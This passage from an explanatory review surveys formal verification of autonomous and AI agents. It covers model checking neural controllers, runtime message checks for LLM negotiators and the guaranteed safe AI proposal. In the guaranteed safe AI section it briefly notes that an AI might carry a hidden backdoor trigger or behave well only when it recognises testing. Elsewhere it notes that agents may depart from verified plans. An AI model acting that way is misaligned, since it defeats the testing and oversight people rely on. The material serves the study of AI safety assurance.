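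Benjumea and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the logic linking the safety agent to the motors replaces every movement command with zero speed after a stop request. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They note that stopping may itself be dangerous if the robot is next to a hazard, and that a simple hardware switch could do what the agent does now. They chose this modest task to demonstrate the method, and hope to move on to behaviour that a switch could not produce, such as returning to a door.

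Regulators have shown some interest in verification. Luckcuck and colleagues cite principles for robots in hazardous places, written with staff of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, under which autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". But Benjumea and colleagues note that nuclear site operators or regulators would still have to accept AJPF's framework and Dafny before practical use. The workshop paper also predicts that convincing regulators will take significant time. Many developers don't face certification yet. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24% of 41 respondents reported that their system had gone through it.

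Even an accepted proof would apply only to the version of the program that the checker ran. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) warns that a safety case may still cite old results after the system has changed, because the change does not automatically trigger a new check. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that rewrites the safety argument whenever a specification or a verification result changes. The tool takes some of its evidence from PRISM, a model checker that, unlike AJPF, can calculate the probability of failures.

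## How far do the guarantees reach when the agent is learned?

AJPF can check a Gwendolen agent because a programmer wrote its plans as explicit rules. A neural agent has no such rules and computes its action from the latest observations, using numerical weights set by training. The designs in the previous section used networks only for perception and left decisions to symbolic code, but developers increasingly use networks for decisions too.

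In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extend model checking to agents controlled by neural networks. They write that such agents can solve much harder tasks than traditionally programmed ones, but that networks are fragile and so "require rigorous guarantees" where safety is at stake. Their method covers systems of several agents, each of which may remember what it has observed. The specifications are formulas of linear temporal logic about quantities such as positions and angles.

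### A network as a list of constraints

A neural network consists mostly of weighted sums. Between them, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its graph has two straight pieces, so a checker can describe it with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable that records which piece applies. If the environment's behaviour is also piecewise linear, the checker can describe a run of ten steps with a finite list of such constraints.

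Suppose a vehicle starts at a position x between 0 and 0.8 and must stay at or below 1. Its network outputs a speed a = max(0, 0.9 − x), and its next position is x + 0.5a.

The quick way to check this is bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here x lies between 0 and 0.8, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the checker treats x and a as independent, the next position lies between 0.05 and 1.25. Because 1.25 is over the limit, the check is inconclusive. But the vehicle could reach 1.25 only if it started at 0.8 and moved at the speed its network outputs for position 0, which cannot happen.

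An exact analysis accounts for how speed depends on position. Since 0.9 − x is never negative in this range, a equals 0.9 − x, and the next position is 0.45 + 0.5x. That lies between 0.45 and 0.85, so the vehicle is safe after one step.

Hosseini and colleagues try the bounds first and use an exact solver only if the bounds are inconclusive. They also use the bounds to fix some yes-or-no variables in advance, as the lower bound of 0.1 on the speed did for the vehicle. This saves a great deal of computation, because a network with 64 ReLU units has 640 of these variables over ten steps, and so up to 2^640 combinations.

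### From ten steps to forever

Whether the vehicle stays at or below 1 for the next ten steps is decidable, because the problem is finite and the solver will finish if it has enough time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every property that has no limit on the number of steps, such as "the vehicle always stays at or below 1". Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, can imitate any computer program, so whether such a network's output will ever pass a given threshold is undecidable for much the same reason as ATL with perfect recall.

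An invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, can still prove safety in particular cases. For the vehicle, the positions from 0 to 0.9 form an invariant, because from any position x in that range the next position, 0.45 + 0.5x, lies between 0.45 and 0.9. Every starting position is in the range and the whole range is below 1, so the vehicle is safe for all time.

Finding an invariant automatically is harder. Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm runs two searches. The first collects the states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on, and succeeds if a step adds nothing new. The second starts with all conceivable states, moves them forward, and succeeds if only safe ones remain. Neither would find the vehicle's invariant. The first fails because the vehicle moves from 0.8 to 0.85, then 0.875, then 0.8875, so each step adds new positions. The second fails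 because a vehicle placed at 1.5 stays there, so the unsafe states never disappear. The algorithm would return "unknown", although the proof is two lines long.

To disprove an "eventually" property, the algorithm can look for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching its target. That loop can repeat forever, so the property is false.

The proof also assumes that only the network's output moves the vehicle. Suppose the track slopes slightly, which adds 0.05 to the position at every step. A vehicle at 0.8 then moves to 0.9, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, which is over the limit. The network outputs 0 from 0.9 onwards, but it has no way to brake or reverse. The proof was correct about the model, which described a level track. The method allows several possible next states, so an engineer who suspected a slope could have included it, and the checker would have found the violation at the fourth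 step. The checker gives no warning about a slope that the model leaves out.

### What the experiments covered

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated control tasks, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Task | Recurrent network | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | One layer of 16 units | Pole stays within a set angle and cart near the centre, forever | Disproved for all four angles, in 2.0 to 2.7 s |
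| Balance a pole on a cart | Two layers of 16 units | Same | Proved for all four angles, in 5.3 to 11.7 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart | One layer of 32 units | Same | Proved for the strictest angle in 41.3 s, timed out on two others |
| Land a spacecraft in wind | Two layers of 32 units | Tilt is below a set angle after ten steps | Decided for all three angles, in 396 to 553 s |

On the landing task, an earlier method took over two hours to check five steps and timed out at six. The new method checked five steps in under a minute. In another test, two or four agents, each using a neural network with two layers of eight units, had to cover landmarks without colliding. The method checked up to nine steps, and the time it took grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

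Factors other than network size also mattered. Both larger cart networks have 32 recurrent units, but only one was easy to verify. The time-outs are also odd, because a pole that always stays within the strictest angle also stays within the looser ones, so the 41-second proof already implies the answers the tool failed to find.

These proofs concern simplified physics. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the simulated tasks with straight-line approximations, and the cart runs on a frictionless track. A guarantee about a physical cart would require adding the approximation error, friction and sensor noise to the model.

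### Why language models are harder

The landing network has a few thousand weights, while a large language model has billions. A much faster solver would not be enough to verify a language-model agent, because verification also requires a model of the environment and a formula to check. Such an agent may browse the web, run programs and write to strangers, and nobody has constraints that describe what those strangers will do.

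The formula is just as hard to supply. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the rule needs a very detailed model of both. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network's weights, which is the grounding problem again.

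### Checking plans and messages

Checking what a language model writes is easier than checking the model itself. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) describe a language-model agent as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow, and suggest coupling it to conventional planners and symbolic verifiers. A written plan is a finite list of steps, so an ordinary program can test it against rules, for example by rejecting any plan that deletes a customer's records before backing them up. Aruta and colleagues' strategy synthesis divides the work the same way.

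But an agent may depart from its plan. On one benchmark that Upreti and colleagues cite, a single task can take more than 150 tool calls, and any of them may return something unexpected. The agent may then repeat, skip or revise a step, and the check on the original plan no longer applies. Checking every tool call just before it runs is safer. Even then, an agent could send the customer's records to the wrong person without breaking the rule about backups.

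Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a program that checks each message between agents against the rules of classical negotiation protocols before the other agent receives it. These rules fix what kinds of message an agent may send, whose turn it is and when the negotiation ends. This is runtime verification, like the monitor on the cruise control agent. It checks the messages that agents actually send, while a model checker would cover every message they could send.

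Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two language models. In free conversation, the agents reached a deal about 97% of the time with one and 93.3% with the other. With a fixed protocol, both reached 100%. The difference is only one or two negotiations out of 30, which is weak evidence that the protocol helps. Adding the message checks made outcomes less variable for both language models. A third task, in which three parties had to divide goods fairly, succeeded only 4.2% of the time and produced no usable results.

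Their auction experiment is more informative. In a sealed-bid auction for one item where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders provably can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. One language model bid its exact valuation in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were close. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will bid honestly. A message checker can't enforce honesty either, because it has no access to the agent's private valuation. The experimenters knew the valuation only because they had put it in the prompt.

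### Proofs by a language model about other software

Language models have recently made software much easier to verify formally. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic, which carried out the project with a company called Theorem, says verification on this scale used to take experts years.

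The proofs cover 239 entry points that developers already used for fuzz testing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover every input under 64 megabytes, whereas fuzz testing tries only a sample, and they apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

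This is a large advance for software, but it gives no guarantee about Claude's behaviour. Each proof is about a library, whose instructions have an exact meaning. If an agent uses a verified library to open a file, the proof rules out certain crashes, but it does not restrict which files the agent opens or what the agent does with their contents.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious case for formal guarantees on advanced AI. They argue that once AI systems become dangerous enough, developers should have to show with high confidence that their systems are safe, and that testing alone cannot show this. Testers may miss a serious failure, or someone may have planted a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

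Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't

The verifier can check the network's output, such as a control program that the AI system has written for a power plant, instead of analysing the network itself. This avoids the problem of network size. The untrusted system can be arbitrarily large and opaque, as long as none of its output is used without a proof. The remaining difficulty is writing a world model and a specification good enough to make the proof meaningful.

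The world model and the specification can each be more or less rigorous. At the weak end, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and the specification is an English sentence that another AI system interprets. At the strong end, the world model is a verified simplification of the laws of physics, and the specification captures everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues expect projects to combine different levels of rigour. Because people are too complicated to predict, they suggest that the world model list a range of possible human behaviours and that the verifier check safety for each one. ATL treats opposing agents in much the same way.

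### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee can weaken quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% probability of safety.

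They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate world models were possible, in which case a verifier could use one too. But a model accurate enough to carry out such a plan may not be accurate enough to verify safety. The plan requires good predictions only along one path the system chooses, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful path, including those that begin with events nobody expected.

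Their last reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In the sloping track example, an engineer who reads "next position = x + 0.5a" can see that the equation omits gravity, which would be harder to notice from a list of passed tests alone.

Critics also question the comparison with engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory made such failures rare. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that structural engineers use their models to estimate forces and tolerances, while proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope for far more, namely very strong proofs about the world. The history of bridges supports using better theory and explicit safety margins, but it is weaker evidence for relying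 on proofs about an AI system acting among people.

A defender of the approach, responding to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have built. The cart experiments give this some support, since two networks with the same number of units differed greatly in how hard they were to verify. Undecidability is also less of an obstacle for a designer, who needs only one system that can be proved safe. But this is a plan for replacing today's language models, so it doesn't help verify the ones already in use.

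The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by FAR.AI, stresses the gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Better tools can close only some of these gaps. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model writes the world model as a program, and a checker confirms that the program reproduces the declared rules exactly, so any remaining error lies in those rules or in perception. For the vehicle, such a checker would confirm that the program correctly implements a level track. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining a formally analysable model as they act. Such an agent might notice that it always ends up 0.05 further along than predicted, but it would have only four steps to do so.

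Dalrymple works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the Safeguarded AI programme. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now describes two main areas of work. One is speculative, long-term work on the theory and infrastructure for formal methods that use AI, and the other applies existing techniques to important practical problems. The programme's vision is a world in which systems such as the software that controls physical machinery carry quantitative guarantees. Related work has also concentrated on software. VeriBench, presented in a late 2025 issue of the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?*, tests whether language models can turn Python programs into verified code with theorems and proofs. These goals have clear specifications and are much closer to verifying the satellite controller than to guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful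 advice.
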